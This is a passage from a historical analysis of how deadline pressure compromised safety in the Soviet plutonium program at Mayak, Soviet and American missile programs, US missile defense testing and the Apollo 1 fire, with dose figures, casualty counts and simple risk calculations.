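*Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* (Deltour, Tretyakov and colleagues, 2015) gives the yearly average until 1953. That figure is a rough minimum for several years and plants, so it does not conflict with a much higher average at one plant in its worst year. *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers* (Sokolnikov, Preston and colleagues, 2015) gives the career totals. People hired by 1953 could receive less in a whole career than the average reactor worker received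 in 1949 alone, because many of them arrived after the worst period or worked in less exposed places, such as the repair shops.

The studies also measured radiation doses differently. Sokolnikov and colleagues estimated the dose to the colon, which the rest of the body partly shields, and corrected the badge readings for other kinds of radiation. The older averages appear to be closer to the raw readings. The peak averages are therefore good evidence of conditions in the worst years, but multiplying them by years of service would exaggerate the dose most people received.

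Hanford's gamma-ray limit, the Manhattan Project's 0.1 roentgen a day, was barely stricter than the Soviet limit per shift. In 1949, the average reactor worker at Mayak received more than three times what either limit allowed in a year. Hanford deliberately kept its workers well below the limit, so the gap in actual doses was even wider. *Mayak Worker Dosimetry Study Project 2.4* (Vasilenko, Gorelov and colleagues, 2007), a joint Russian and American report, found that Mayak had the highest long-term doses of any of the large studies of nuclear workers, including those at Hanford.

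*Doses to workers in the United States nuclear weapons program* puts the collective external dose, the sum of all workers' individual doses, at 1,720 person-sieverts for the entire American program from 1940 to 1960. The 9,213 people in the Mayak cohort hired between 1948 and 1953 averaged 0.69 gray, for a collective dose of about 6,400 person-gray. For gamma rays, a gray is about the same as a sievert, so this one Soviet site gave its early recruits about 3.7 times the collective dose of the whole American program. The ratio is approximate because some of the Soviet doses came after 1960 and the two totals use different methods.

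### The reactor repair of 1949

The A reactor reached full power on June 22, 1948, with about 150 tonnes of uranium, which was all the country had.

The fuel came in short pieces called slugs, each sealed in aluminum and stacked in vertical aluminum tubes that carried cooling water. The aluminum corroded. Damaged slugs swelled and blocked the water, so the fuel overheated and the tubes began to fail. Water then leaked into the graphite, and by late 1948 the leaks were massive and the graphite was soaked.

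Operators normally unloaded the reactor by letting the slugs drop into buckets under water, which shielded people from the radiation. But slugs unloaded this way could not go back into the reactor, and there was no spare uranium to replace them. The repaired reactor would have stood idle until the mines produced enough uranium for a new load.

The program's leaders decided to save the fuel. Workers pulled the slugs up through the top of the reactor into the central hall, where people had to work close to them. They took out 39,000 slugs, many of them stuck in damaged tubes. The reactor was back at full power on March 26, 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29.

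Cochran and colleagues report that more than 30 percent of the reactor's workers received between 100 and 400 rem that year, and that some received more. Both the repair and ordinary unloading contributed to these doses. It was especially dangerous when slugs jammed in the buckets during unloading.

Hanford's spare channels were useful only because the Americans had fuel to fill them. The Soviet reactor had no reserve of uranium, so its operators had to respond to a mechanical failure in a way that exposed people to radiation.

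### Why measuring doses did not protect workers

Mayak monitored its workers' radiation exposure from the start, using badges with film that darkens when radiation strikes it. About 80 percent of the yearly doses in the cohort study come from badge readings, and researchers reconstructed the others from work histories. The reactor also had a system to contain an accidental release, with cloth filters for radioactive dust and activated carbon for iodine.

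A film badge shows a dose only after the wearer has received it, so it protects people only if somebody acts on the reading. At Mayak, acting on the readings would have meant producing less plutonium. If the separation plant had sent workers home when they reached the dose limit in 1951, it would have needed nearly four times as many workers or a much cleaner building. The authorities punished staff for missing the reactor's plutonium quota, for falling behind plan at the separation plant and for late deliveries to the metal plant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Nuclear Bomb Drive Took a Vast Human Toll*, Beria reportedly kept two lists, one of scientists to decorate if the bomb worked and one of people to shoot if it failed. A supervisor who stopped work over a badge reading would have been taking a personal risk.

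The workers who monitored radiation at the reactor were also in danger. Between 1948 and 1955, they accumulated an average of 108 rem each, about half the dose of the workers in the central hall.

The rules later became more practical because they specified what had to happen when a worker exceeded a limit. From 1954 or 1955, anyone who received more than 45 rem in one year or 75 rem in two had to move to a job without radiation for six months. These thresholds were higher than the original yearly limit. Doses had already fallen by the time they took effect.

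Counts of the injured vary. Cochran and colleagues cite 2,089 diagnoses of radiation sickness from the early years. They also cite a separate count of about 1,500 chronic cases and 40 acute ones, eight of them fatal, for the first 20 years. According to published data, 17,245 people exceeded 25 rem in a year, and Thomas Rabl's 2012 article on the Environment & Society Portal gives the same number of overdoses for 1948 to 1958. But only 13,434 members of the cohort started work before 1959, so the figure of 17,245 may include staff from other departments or count some people more than once.

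### The Techa River

Separating plutonium leaves a highly radioactive liquid. Hanford stored its most dangerous liquid waste in underground tanks, some of which later leaked. Mayak released much of its own into the Techa, a small river that supplied villages downstream with drinking water. Cochran and Norris put the discharge up to September 1951 at 76 million cubic meters, containing 2.75 million curies of radioactivity. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.)

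About 28,000 people lived in 38 villages along the Techa, and about 124,000 along the wider river system. Nobody warned them. The 1,200 residents of Metlino, seven kilometers below the outlet, received the highest doses, an estimated 1.64 gray to the bone marrow.

In the summer of 1951, a survey found heavy contamination along the river and traces as far away as the Arctic Ocean. That September the plant began sending the waste to Lake Karachay, which has no outlet. Decades later, radiation near the lake's discharge pipe could still deliver a lethal dose within an hour. Mayak also kept some waste in tanks, one of which exploded in 1957.

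Officials built dams to hold back the contaminated water, fenced off the floodplain and gave some villages new wells. They began moving people away only in 1953 and took eight years to finish, the Los Angeles Times reported. When villagers complained of nosebleeds and exhaustion, the authorities told doctors not to mention radiation.

### What the health studies found

A study of 28,100 people exposed along the Techa River found statistically significant increases in leukemia cases and deaths. Later studies of residents found that deaths from solid cancers also rose with dose.

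Sokolnikov and colleagues counted 1,825 deaths among the workers up to 2008 from solid cancers outside the lungs, liver and bones. They excluded those three sites because inhaled plutonium collects there and they wanted to measure the effect of external radiation. After adjusting for plutonium, they found that each gray of external radiation raised the death rate from the remaining cancers by 12 percent (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 21 percent). At the early recruits' average dose of 0.69 gray, the increase is about 8 percent.

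Comparing Mayak workers only with the general population would have missed this harm. Deltour and colleagues found that, between 1998 and 2010, men who had worked in the main plants and still lived in Mayak's closed city died at about two-thirds the rate of Russian men in general. Employers hire healthy people, and the city had better housing and pay than most of the country. The radiation effect shows up only when researchers compare workers who received high doses with those who received low doses. They could do this half a century later because Mayak had kept the badge readings, which did little for the workers in 1949.

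### Why Mayak was so much worse than Hanford

Haste clearly contributed to the neglect of workers' health. Holloway notes that Arkadii Kruglov, an industry veteran whose history of the program he was reviewing, showed this but never questioned the need for urgency. But Hanford was even faster, with less than ten months between the start of its first reactor and the Trinity test, compared with 14 months between the start of the A reactor and the first Soviet test. The race for a first bomb also cannot explain why doses at the separation plant peaked two years after the Soviets had one. By then the government wanted more bombs. A former employee recalled in a translated interview, *Yevgeny Ilyich Mikerin (born 1928)*, that the separation plant was so dirty that there were plans to close and replace it. Instead, the government rebuilt it and sharply increased plutonium production.

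Zhang, Preston and colleagues (2017), in *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, attribute the exposures to "inadequate knowledge of the radioactive materials". Ignorance may help explain why workers inhaled so much plutonium, since they had no respirators until the late 1950s, but it does not explain the gamma doses well. Soviet officials had set almost the same limit as the Americans and had badge readings showing that people were exceeding it. They could also have found out where the waste in the river was going by surveying it sooner.

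The country was also poor and devastated by the war. Poverty best explains the lack of spare uranium, because even Beria could not obtain ore that nobody had mined. It explains the lack of protection less convincingly, because the program could obtain expensive materials when production depended on them. Engineers at the separation plant coated much of the equipment with silver or gold to stop corrosion.

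The remaining explanation for the high doses is a political system in which refusing was dangerous. Villagers did not know what they were drinking, doctors could not tell them, and Beria, the police chief, ran the project. This explains why there was so little resistance to high doses, but not why the leaders tolerated them. Efforts to reduce exposure at the separation plant began to work in 1952, while Stalin was alive and Beria was still in charge, so the same system could protect workers better once its leaders decided to. Americans could quit their jobs and sue their employers, but Hanford still released radioactive iodine over its neighbors without telling them.

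Comparing two sites cannot show how much each cause contributed, because the causes reinforced each other. In the 1949 repair, scarcity made the fuel irreplaceable, the deadline ruled out waiting for more, and the workers could not refuse. The later fall in doses does not separate the causes either, because equipment, knowledge and politics all improved within a few years. Britain's plutonium plant at Sellafield provides a partial check. Britain was also short of money after the war and in a hurry to build a bomb, but its workers could quit, and their doses were lower than Mayak's. The check is only partial because Britain was less badly damaged than the Soviet Union and some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

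## Long-range missiles and missile defense fielded before testing was finished

By the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union were hurrying to build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons between continents in about half an hour. A missile full of propellant can explode like a large bomb even without a warhead, so a shortcut on the launch pad could kill many people at once.

### The R-16 explosion of October 24, 1960

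The R-16 was a two-stage Soviet missile from Mikhail Yangel's design bureau. Its fuel and oxidizer ignited on contact and were poisonous and corrosive. Planners had scheduled the first launch for July 1961. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, moved it up to November 7, 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. The date was not set in response to a military threat, although the rivalry with the United States was real.

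Nedelin also chaired the state commission in charge of the test. General Konstantin Gerchik ran the test range, but he was Nedelin's deputy on the commission and his subordinate in the army. On October 23 the crew fueled the missile, and all nonessential staff should have left the pad. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reports that Nedelin and Yangel stayed with about 150 others. Neither Gerchik nor the officer responsible for testing the R-16 felt able to enforce the rules against their commander.

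The missile was already leaking more than 140 drops of fuel a minute, which the managers judged acceptable. Then technicians sent a command to burst the membranes that kept oxidizer in the second-stage tank from reaching the engine. A fault in the control panel caused membranes in the first stage to burst instead. Once those membranes had burst, the missile could stand fueled for no more than two days. A few minutes later, valves on a first-stage engine fired on their own, and a power distributor failed.

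The safest course was to drain the missile, but nobody had written a procedure for it, and the corrosive propellants would have left the missile unfit to launch. Gerchik later said that his team proposed draining it anyway and that the leadership refused. Nedelin reportedly shouted that in a nuclear war there would be no chance for such things. As in the Mayak reactor repair of 1949, the leaders chose to put workers in danger rather than lose the hardware.

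So the crew repaired the missile while it was fueled. In 1989 the magazine Ogonyok published the first account in the official Soviet press, which called this one of the gravest violations of safety precautions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of '60 Launch-Pad Disaster*, Ogonyok also said workers had removed hatches and done welding on the fueled rocket.

The next day the Kremlin called Nedelin at least twice to ask when the missile would fly. The commission had a viewing terrace 800 meters away, but after another delay he went back to the pad and sat on a chair 15 to 20 meters from the missile. His subordinates followed him. About 250 people were near the missile half an hour before the planned launch.

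By then technicians were doing several tests and launch preparations at the same time. One test had left a sequencing switch, which turned on the missile's systems in order during flight, in its post-launch position. Somebody had to return it to zero, and on the way it passed through the position that opened a valve and started the second-stage engine, a backup for the normal ignition in flight. This would have been harmless on an unpowered missile, but the crew had already switched on the onboard batteries, possibly because they worried about how they would perform in the cold. The crew had also burst the second-stage membranes, so only that valve kept the propellants out of the engine. Universe Magazine adds that engineers had disabled the devices meant to block premature commands.

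At 6:45 p.m. the second-stage engine fired and burned through the first-stage tank below it. Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette with colleagues, at least two of whom hoped to talk him into another delay.

An official list compiled within days counted 74 people killed at the pad and 49 injured. Sixteen of the injured died later, which raised the toll to 90, and searchers found two more bodies outside the perimeter, for a total of 92. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* gives a toll of at least 91, and Smithsonian Magazine gives nearly 100. Secrecy made both the record and the treatment of the injured worse. Officials refused to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned its patients until doctors had asked several times. Newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the families of other victims to tell the same story.

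Leonid Brezhnev, then a senior Soviet official, led the inquiry. It blamed a control system that allowed the valve to open during launch preparations, and found that resetting the switch before turning on the power would have prevented the fire. It also criticized managers for trusting a complex missile too much and making decisions without thorough analysis. Brezhnev said the guilty had already been punished, and the commission disciplined nobody.

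The inquiry recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch preparations and better safety measures. It also called for the pad to be repaired within 10 to 15 days so that testing could resume in November. The R-16 did not fly until February 1961, still about five months ahead of the original plan, so it is hard to argue that the program needed the November deadline. The technical recommendations addressed how the engine came to fire, but they would not have made it easier for Gerchik to order a marshal off the pad.

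### Why the United States built missiles and bases together

In 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann advised the US Air Force that hydrogen bombs would soon be light enough for a missile to carry. President Dwight Eisenhower gave the Atlas missile program the highest national priority the following year. American leaders feared that if the Soviet Union fielded such missiles first, it could destroy American bombers on the ground. (The "missile gap" that politicians later warned of turned out not to exist.)

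A missile cannot deter anyone without a launch site and a trained crew, and these take years to prepare. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the program, therefore had contractors develop the Atlas missile while others built the bases and the Air Force trained the crews. He also started a second missile, Titan, with different contractors, in case Atlas failed. The Manhattan Project had pursued two bomb designs for the same reason.

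The first Atlas flight, in June 1957, lasted less than a minute. The Air Force declared the missile operational in September 1959, although engineers were still changing it. Three successive models, the D, E and F, needed different kinds of base, and only the F stood upright in an underground silo. Each time designers changed the missile, builders risked having to tear out work they had just finished. The Air Force retired all its Atlas missiles by 1965, after using some of the silos for only about three years.

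Schriever delivered a working missile force within about five years of the order, as he had been asked to. But his crews had to practice with live propellants at untested sites.

### Accidents in the silos

On December 3, 1960, less than six weeks after the R-16 explosion, a crew at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California finished a practice countdown and began lowering a fully fueled Titan I back into its silo. The elevator gave way, and the missile fell and exploded, but nobody died. According to an Air Force safety handbook, the designers had sized the elevator's counterweights for raising a fueled missile to fire it and had not considered that in peacetime a crew would have to lower it again. The R-16's designers had similarly provided no way to drain the missile. Both teams had planned for a launch but neglected what happens when one is called off, which is much more common in practice.

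Between June 1963 and May 1964, four of the 72 Atlas F silos blew up while crews were practicing with propellants. The crews survived behind blast doors. An Air Force handbook also describes a silo test in which oxygen built up to dangerous levels. The safety engineer advised against continuing but had no authority to stop the test. Managers went ahead, and the resulting fire destroyed the missile.

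The deadliest accident happened during an upgrade. By 1965 the Air Force had 54 of the newer Titan II missiles in silos in Arkansas, Kansas and Arizona, and it hired construction crews to strengthen the sites against a Soviet attack. The Air Force removed the warhead from the missile at a silo near Searcy, Arkansas, but left the missile in place, full of fuel and oxidizer.

On August 9, 55 workers were working across the silo's nine levels, painting, welding and flushing the hydraulic systems. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Accident (1965)* reports that a welder accidentally struck a hydraulic line with his welding rod. Fluid sprayed out and caught fire, the lights failed, and the fire quickly used up the oxygen. Most of the men headed for the emergency ladder. Fifty-two suffocated, and one drowned in hydraulic fluid.

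The only two survivors escaped through a cable passage to the control center. Gary Lay, 17 and on his first day, went through the flames to reach it. Hubert Saunders had worked at other silos and knew the layout.

Investigators attributed the fire to human error, but they also listed poor ventilation, an elevator without its own power supply and the lack of other exits. More people could have died, because the power failure had stopped the air conditioning and the silo warmed that night to 80 degrees Fahrenheit, above the oxidizer's boiling point of about 70. The temperature fell before anything exploded. The Air Force suspended the upgrade, which it had completed at 21 of the 54 silos, according to press reports collected in US Deadly Events' *Titan II ICBM silo fire leading to workmen suffocation*.

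Any program that fields a system early and improves it later has to send people to work on equipment that is already in use. But the fire cannot be blamed simply on the original crash program, since the silo had been on alert for two years and the work was meant to strengthen it.

### The origin of system safety

Until then the Air Force had mostly learned about safety from crashes. Investigators studied what went wrong, engineers fixed it, and pilots flew again. This is tolerable when there are many flights and each accident destroys one aircraft, but it is a poor way to learn about a silo, where one explosion can destroy a missile and a base that took years to build, and could involve a nuclear warhead.

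The Air Force's missile division issued its first system safety requirement in 1962, and a specification for wider use followed in September 1963. System safety means making someone clearly responsible for finding hazards while a design is still on paper, then tracking each hazard until it is removed or controlled. Minuteman was the first missile whose contracts required such a program. In 1969 the Pentagon made the approach a standard for all the armed services, and revised versions remain in use.

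Histories of the field usually credit the silo accidents with prompting the first requirement, but only the Titan I elevator accident came before it. The Atlas F explosions and the Arkansas fire came later and can only have strengthened the case. They also suggest that a design rule could do little for sites that were already built.

A simple hazard analysis of the 1965 upgrade could have looked like this:

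| Hazard | Possible cause | Worst result | Way to control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic fluid catches fire | Welder damages a line under pressure | Smoke fills the silo | Empty the lines before welding |
| Workers cannot get out | Elevator loses power and the ladder is crowded | Everyone inside suffocates | Add an exit and limit the number of workers |
| Oxidizer overheats | Power failure stops the cooling | Missile explodes | Unload the missile before work starts |

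System safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard altogether, for example by emptying a hydraulic line before anyone welds near it. If they cannot, they add a protective device or, failing that, a warning, such as a sign telling welders to be careful. They rely on training and procedures only as a last resort.

An analyst can also compare the controls with rough numbers. Suppose the work takes 40 days at each of 54 silos, or 2,160 days in all, and the chance of a fire is 1 in 10,000 per day. If 55 people are inside and none can escape, then

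expected deaths = 2,160 × 0.0001 × 55 = 11.9.

An extra exit that let nine out of ten people escape would cut this to 1.2. Emptying the lines would do the same if it made a fire ten times less likely, and doing both would cut it to 0.12. These inputs are invented, and real analysts often have little better. But the ranking of these options does not depend much on the daily chance of a fire. Even if that chance is wrong by a factor of five, putting 55 people in a shaft with one crowded ladder is still a bad plan.

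### The warning of a "rush to failure"

Haste in missile defense mostly endangers the people being defended, not the crew, because an interceptor that misses leaves a city unprotected. The American systems discussed here destroy a warhead by colliding with it, which engineers call "hit-to-kill". Above the atmosphere, the collision happens at several kilometers per second.

In the late 1990s the Clinton administration planned only three intercept tests before deciding whether to deploy a national missile defense. The Pentagon's missile defense organization asked a panel under Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, to review its flight tests. In February 1998 the panel warned of a "rush to failure" (Cerniello 1998, *Panel Criticizes U.S. 'Rush' To Deploy Missile Defense Systems*) and called the national program's schedule "very high risk". According to the Arms Control Association's *Ballistic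 Missile Defense*, managers under political pressure had accepted more technical risk and reduced testing.

The panel argued that rushing had delayed deployment because tests failed and engineers had to repeat work. In passages quoted by the Acronym Institute, the panel partly blamed a basic misunderstanding of what developmental tests are for. These tests should reveal faults, and a program that needs every test to succeed for political reasons will learn less from them.

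Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, rejected the criticism in *The ABM Treaty--Not Political Pressure* (1998). He argued that the pressure came from an urgent missile threat and blamed the technical risk mainly on the administration's policies. That August, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, which made his claim of an urgent threat look stronger.

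The Pentagon moved its target date from 2003 to 2005. Boese's *NMD Program Again Criticized by Independent Review Panel* reports that a second Welch review, in November 1999, found that the restructuring had reduced the risks but that tests were still late and hardware was in short supply. President Bill Clinton put off the decision to deploy in September 2000, after two of the first three intercept attempts missed.

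The history of THAAD, a defense against shorter-range missiles that the panel reviewed, fits the panel's view that slower development can produce a working weapon sooner. THAAD missed in its first six intercept attempts, between 1995 and 1999, and then hit twice. Its developers spent the next several years redesigning it before they tried again, and since 2006 it has hit its target in every completed intercept test. The comparison is not exact, because intercepting shorter-range missiles is easier than intercepting intercontinental ones.

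### The defense ordered in 2002

President George W. Bush ordered the military in December 2002 to begin fielding a homeland missile defense in 2004. The main part was the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, or GMD, a set of interceptors in silos in Alaska and California meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. In the most recent intercept test, the week before Bush's order, the interceptor had missed its target.

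Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had already freed the new Missile Defense Agency from much of the Pentagon's normal acquisition process. Most large programs must set firm requirements and a baseline for cost and schedule, and go through independent operational testing before full production. Rumsfeld allowed the agency to put off these steps, field an early version and improve it over time. The agency could therefore move quickly and change its plans without months of approvals, but auditors often had no stable original estimate to compare with later costs.

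The agency installed the first interceptor in Alaska in July 2004 without having made another intercept attempt. In attempts in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptors failed to leave their silos. The version it had fielded did not hit a target until September 2006.

| Period | Intercept attempts | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to December 2002 | 8 | 5 |
| December 2004 to December 2008 | 5 | 3 |
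| January 2010 to July 2013 | 3 | 0 |
| June 2014 to December 2023 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

The total leaves out a 2007 test in which the target failed. Counting that test as a failure would lower the success rate from 60 to 57 percent.

The early hits should count for somewhat less. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* reports that in the first, in 1999, the interceptor was guided by data from the test range instead of the system's own sensors. Later tests were more demanding. In March 2019 the agency fired two interceptors at one intercontinental-class missile target, as Wasserbly reported in *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*. In December 2023 an interceptor whose booster can burn either two or three stages hit an intermediate-range target, Janes reported. The four straight hits since 2014 are encouraging, but they span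 more than nine years.

Two of the three consecutive misses were the first two tests of a newer kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that collides with the warhead. The agency had begun fielding it in 2008, before any intercept test, and had delivered about a dozen by the time of the second miss in December 2010. It then had to stop deliveries, find the fault (vibration that upset the guidance system) and plan repairs for interceptors already built. The cracked mask seal described earlier created the same problem, but each interceptor cost tens of millions of dollars. GAO's 2012 audit of missile defense found that the cost of proving that this version worked had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion.

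In August 2019 the agency canceled its next attempt to replace the kill vehicle, the Redesigned Kill Vehicle, after costs had more than tripled. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled* reports that experts inside and outside the program had warned about its technical problems, and that neither the agency nor its contractors dealt with them adequately. So the experts knew about the problems but could not stop the work.

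The agency now plans to field a new interceptor from 2028. In 2024 GAO warned that its developers again meant to overlap design and production, on a schedule already optimistic compared with those of similar weapons. Lockheed Martin (2026), which is building the interceptor, did not expect to reach the critical design review until late 2026. In that review, engineers judge whether a design is ready to build.

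### Is a partly tested defense better than none?

Supporters of early fielding reply that the alternative in 2004 was no defense at all. The Heritage Foundation (2000) had argued that Americans would remain vulnerable until the United States deployed a system, and called the Welch panel's warnings overstated. If an interceptor has even a modest chance of saving a city, it may be worth having while engineers improve it.

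Simple arithmetic favors this view. Suppose each interceptor has a 60 percent chance of hitting, and commanders fire four at one warhead. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one hits is

1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.974, or about 97 percent.

Twenty tests are too few to estimate the true interception rate precisely, and it could plausibly be from about 36 to 81 percent. At 36 percent, four interceptors would still stop a warhead 83 percent of the time. The United States has 44 interceptors, enough to fire four at each of 11 warheads.

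The 97 percent figure assumes that interceptors fail independently, but interceptors built to the same design share its faults. If the vibration problem or a faulty silo affects one, it may affect all four. If there were a 25 percent chance that some shared fault disabled every interceptor, the probability of success would fall from 97 to about 73 percent, and firing more interceptors would barely help. Testing is the main way to find shared faults, so fielding many copies before testing weakens the case for relying on large numbers. An attacker might also use decoys or fire when the crew did not expect it.

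Whether the deadline was necessary is a separate matter. North Korea first flew an intercontinental missile in July 2017, 13 years after the first interceptor went into its silo. In hindsight there was time to test the kill vehicles before building them in quantity, and the country would probably have had more reliable ones by 2017 if it had done so. Nobody could have been sure of that in 2002. When North Korea prepared to test a long-range missile in the summer of 2006, the United States had a defense to put on alert, although that version had yet to hit anything. (The North Korean missile failed soon after launch.)

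The case for early fielding is therefore strongest for a small first batch, which gives some protection if the threat arrives early and leaves few units to repair if tests reveal a fault. The case is much weaker for continuing to produce a new version that has not yet hit a target, which led to the largest avoidable costs.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a much larger defense, Golden Dome. It is meant to combine existing and new interceptors, sensors and weapons on the ground and in space. In May 2025, Trump promised to deliver it for $175 billion before his term ends in January 2029. Officials now aim for an initial capability by the summer of 2028 and completion in 2035, and estimate the cost at $185 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

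The Congressional Budget Office estimated that Golden Dome would cost up to $1.2 trillion over 20 years and judged that it would still probably fail to stop an all-out attack (Bloomberg Government, *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says*, 2026). The two figures measure different things. The budget office priced the goals in Trump's order because the program had not disclosed its design. David Mosher, who heads the budget office's national security work, said the Golden Dome office had refused its requests for briefings (Breaking Defense, 2026).

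A senator said at a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing that General Michael Guetlein, who directs the program, has "extraordinary authorities". Guetlein justified the urgency in his *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein* (2026) by pointing to a new generation of missile threats. The Missile Defense Agency's director, Collins, said in a written statement that the agency leads the integration and testing of the whole system. The agency also develops some of the parts, so it is especially important that someone outside it judges the tests.

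That judge would normally be the Pentagon's independent testing office. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office in May 2025, shortly after it decided to add Golden Dome to the programs it oversees. He said the cuts would remove redundant work and save over $300 million a year. Several sources told Defense News (2025) that the Golden Dome decision was the final provocation, and that officials feared oversight would slow the program and raise its cost. The timing fits their account, but the sources were anonymous, and tensions with the office went back much further.

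GAO reported that the testing office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Its space and strategic group, the closest to Golden Dome's work, fell from 14 positions to 3, then rose to 9. Over the same fiscal year, the number of programs the office oversaw dropped from 265 to 173, though some of those had been canceled, merged or finished testing. Defense News reported that only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on the Pentagon's rapid development pathway were on the office's oversight list in February 2026. Hegseth has defended the general approach, saying "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

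Immature technology has caused delays on the rapid pathway, which gives reason to doubt that trade. The problem affected 18 of the 40 programs that entered the pathway between 2018 and 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), and some programs were ending without a weapon the troops could use. Golden Dome's satellites face a similar problem. GAO (2026) found that the agency building a planned network of at least 300 to 500 satellites, for missile tracking and other missions, had overestimated how ready some of the technology was. Each satellite will need replacing about every five years, so a late design could still go into the next batch, but the first satellites have to work for Golden Dome to meet its 2028 date.

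Golden Dome's first large tests, including one in New Mexico in June 2026, focused on command software and the links between sensors and weapons. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) quotes the program's vice director: "We want to learn where failure is so we can build to success". This approach is close to what the Welch panel recommended, and testing the connections early makes sense for a system with so many parts. The vice director planned larger tests over the following year, if Congress funded them.

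Outsiders could count GMD's hits and misses, but they have little information for judging this program's results. In August the testing office removed all its public reports from its website, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The program's deputy director said in November that the command system had "passed with flying colors", but the program has released few details.

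## Apollo and Soyuz in the race to the Moon

In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy proposed that the United States land a man on the Moon and bring him home safely before the end of the decade. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had become the first person in space a month earlier, and the Soviet Union later began its own lunar program. Both countries drew on their missile programs, but Kennedy's deadline was about prestige, and missing it would not have put anyone in danger.

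### The 1969 deadline and the Phillips review

The deadline also suited NASA's managers. George Mueller, who ran the agency's crewed flight programs, argued that slowing down would raise costs by keeping people on the payroll longer, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*. Apollo already cost more than $2.5 billion a year.

By late 1965 Apollo's main contractor, North American Aviation, was badly behind schedule. It was building the command module, which would carry three astronauts; the service module, which held the main engine and supplies; and the second stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket. General Samuel Phillips, the Apollo program director, took a review team to the company that November. His *Phillips Report* (1965) described major tests that had slipped by more than a year, even though NASA had already cut tests and hardware from the plan. The estimated cost of ten second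 stages had more than tripled. The factory was shipping hardware with thousands of hours of work still to do, and NASA's inspectors were finding many defects that the company's inspectors had missed. Phillips also thought the company could do the job better with fewer people.

Mueller sent the company a letter of his own, which NASA published with the report. He listed what NASA had done to ease the schedule, such as leaving several subsystems out of one test spacecraft and canceling seven other spacecraft, some of them mock-ups. He wrote that he had "absolutely no confidence that future commitments will be met."

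Phillips went back in April 1966 and told the company it was moving in the right direction. NASA's administrator, James Webb, apparently did not know about the report until after the fire, and NASA did not tell Congress about it.

### The fire of January 27, 1967

The spacecraft for the first crewed Apollo flight reached Kennedy Space Center in Florida in August 1966. NASA called the mission Apollo 204 and later renamed it Apollo 1. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* lists 113 significant engineering orders (instructions to change or finish something) that the manufacturer had not carried out by delivery. The manufacturer issued another 623 orders after delivery. Test teams worked around the clock for five months, with only Christmas and New Year's Day off, according to American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*. They twice had to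 replace the unit that controlled the cabin's air and temperature. Its corrosive, flammable coolant kept leaking.

On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee climbed into the spacecraft on the launch pad to rehearse a countdown on internal power. NASA classed a test as hazardous if it involved things like rocket propellants, explosives or an altitude chamber. This rocket was unfueled, so nobody had classed the rehearsal that way, and no fire, rescue or medical team was standing by.

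The cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the pressure outside. Ordinary air at sea level has a pressure of 14.7 pounds per square inch, and about 21 percent of it is oxygen, which contributes 3.1 pounds. The cabin therefore had

16.7 / 3.1 = 5.4

times the normal concentration of oxygen. In orbit, at the planned 5 pounds per square inch, the ratio would have been only 1.6. The cabin also contained nylon, plastic foam and other materials that burn fiercely in oxygen, and NASA had no rules for keeping them away from possible sources of sparks.

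Staff received a 209-page revision of the test procedure at 5:30 the evening before the test, and four more pages the next morning. The changes came too late for people to learn the procedure properly, though the board concluded that they did not contribute to the accident. Managers agreed verbally to go ahead, without a completed and signed list of the conditions to meet before the test.

At about 6:31 p.m., after hours of trouble with the radio links, one of the astronauts reported a fire (Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, *Apollo 204 Accident*, 1968).

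| Time after the first report | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 seconds | The cabin bursts |
| 25 seconds | The fire has used up the cabin's oxygen |
| 5 minutes | Workers get the hatch off |
| 9 minutes | The first firefighters arrive |
| 12 minutes | The first doctor arrives |

The hatch opened inward and took at least 90 seconds to remove. As the fire heated the cabin, the rising pressure held the hatch shut. Each extra pound per square inch would add 1,000 pounds of force to a hatch of 1,000 square inches. The astronauts could not have opened it before the cabin burst, and toxic gases killed them soon afterwards. Six technicians kept going back into the smoke to reach them, although many people feared the fire would set off the escape rocket above the spacecraft.

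### How far haste was to blame

The board never identified the source of the fire for certain, but thought the most likely cause was an electrical arc in the wiring near the floor. The New York Times mainly blamed the 1969 deadline. NASA officials denied taking chances to beat the Soviet Union, and Mueller told senators that the program had moved at a deliberate pace, according to Apollo Explorer's *The Apollo Spacecraft*.

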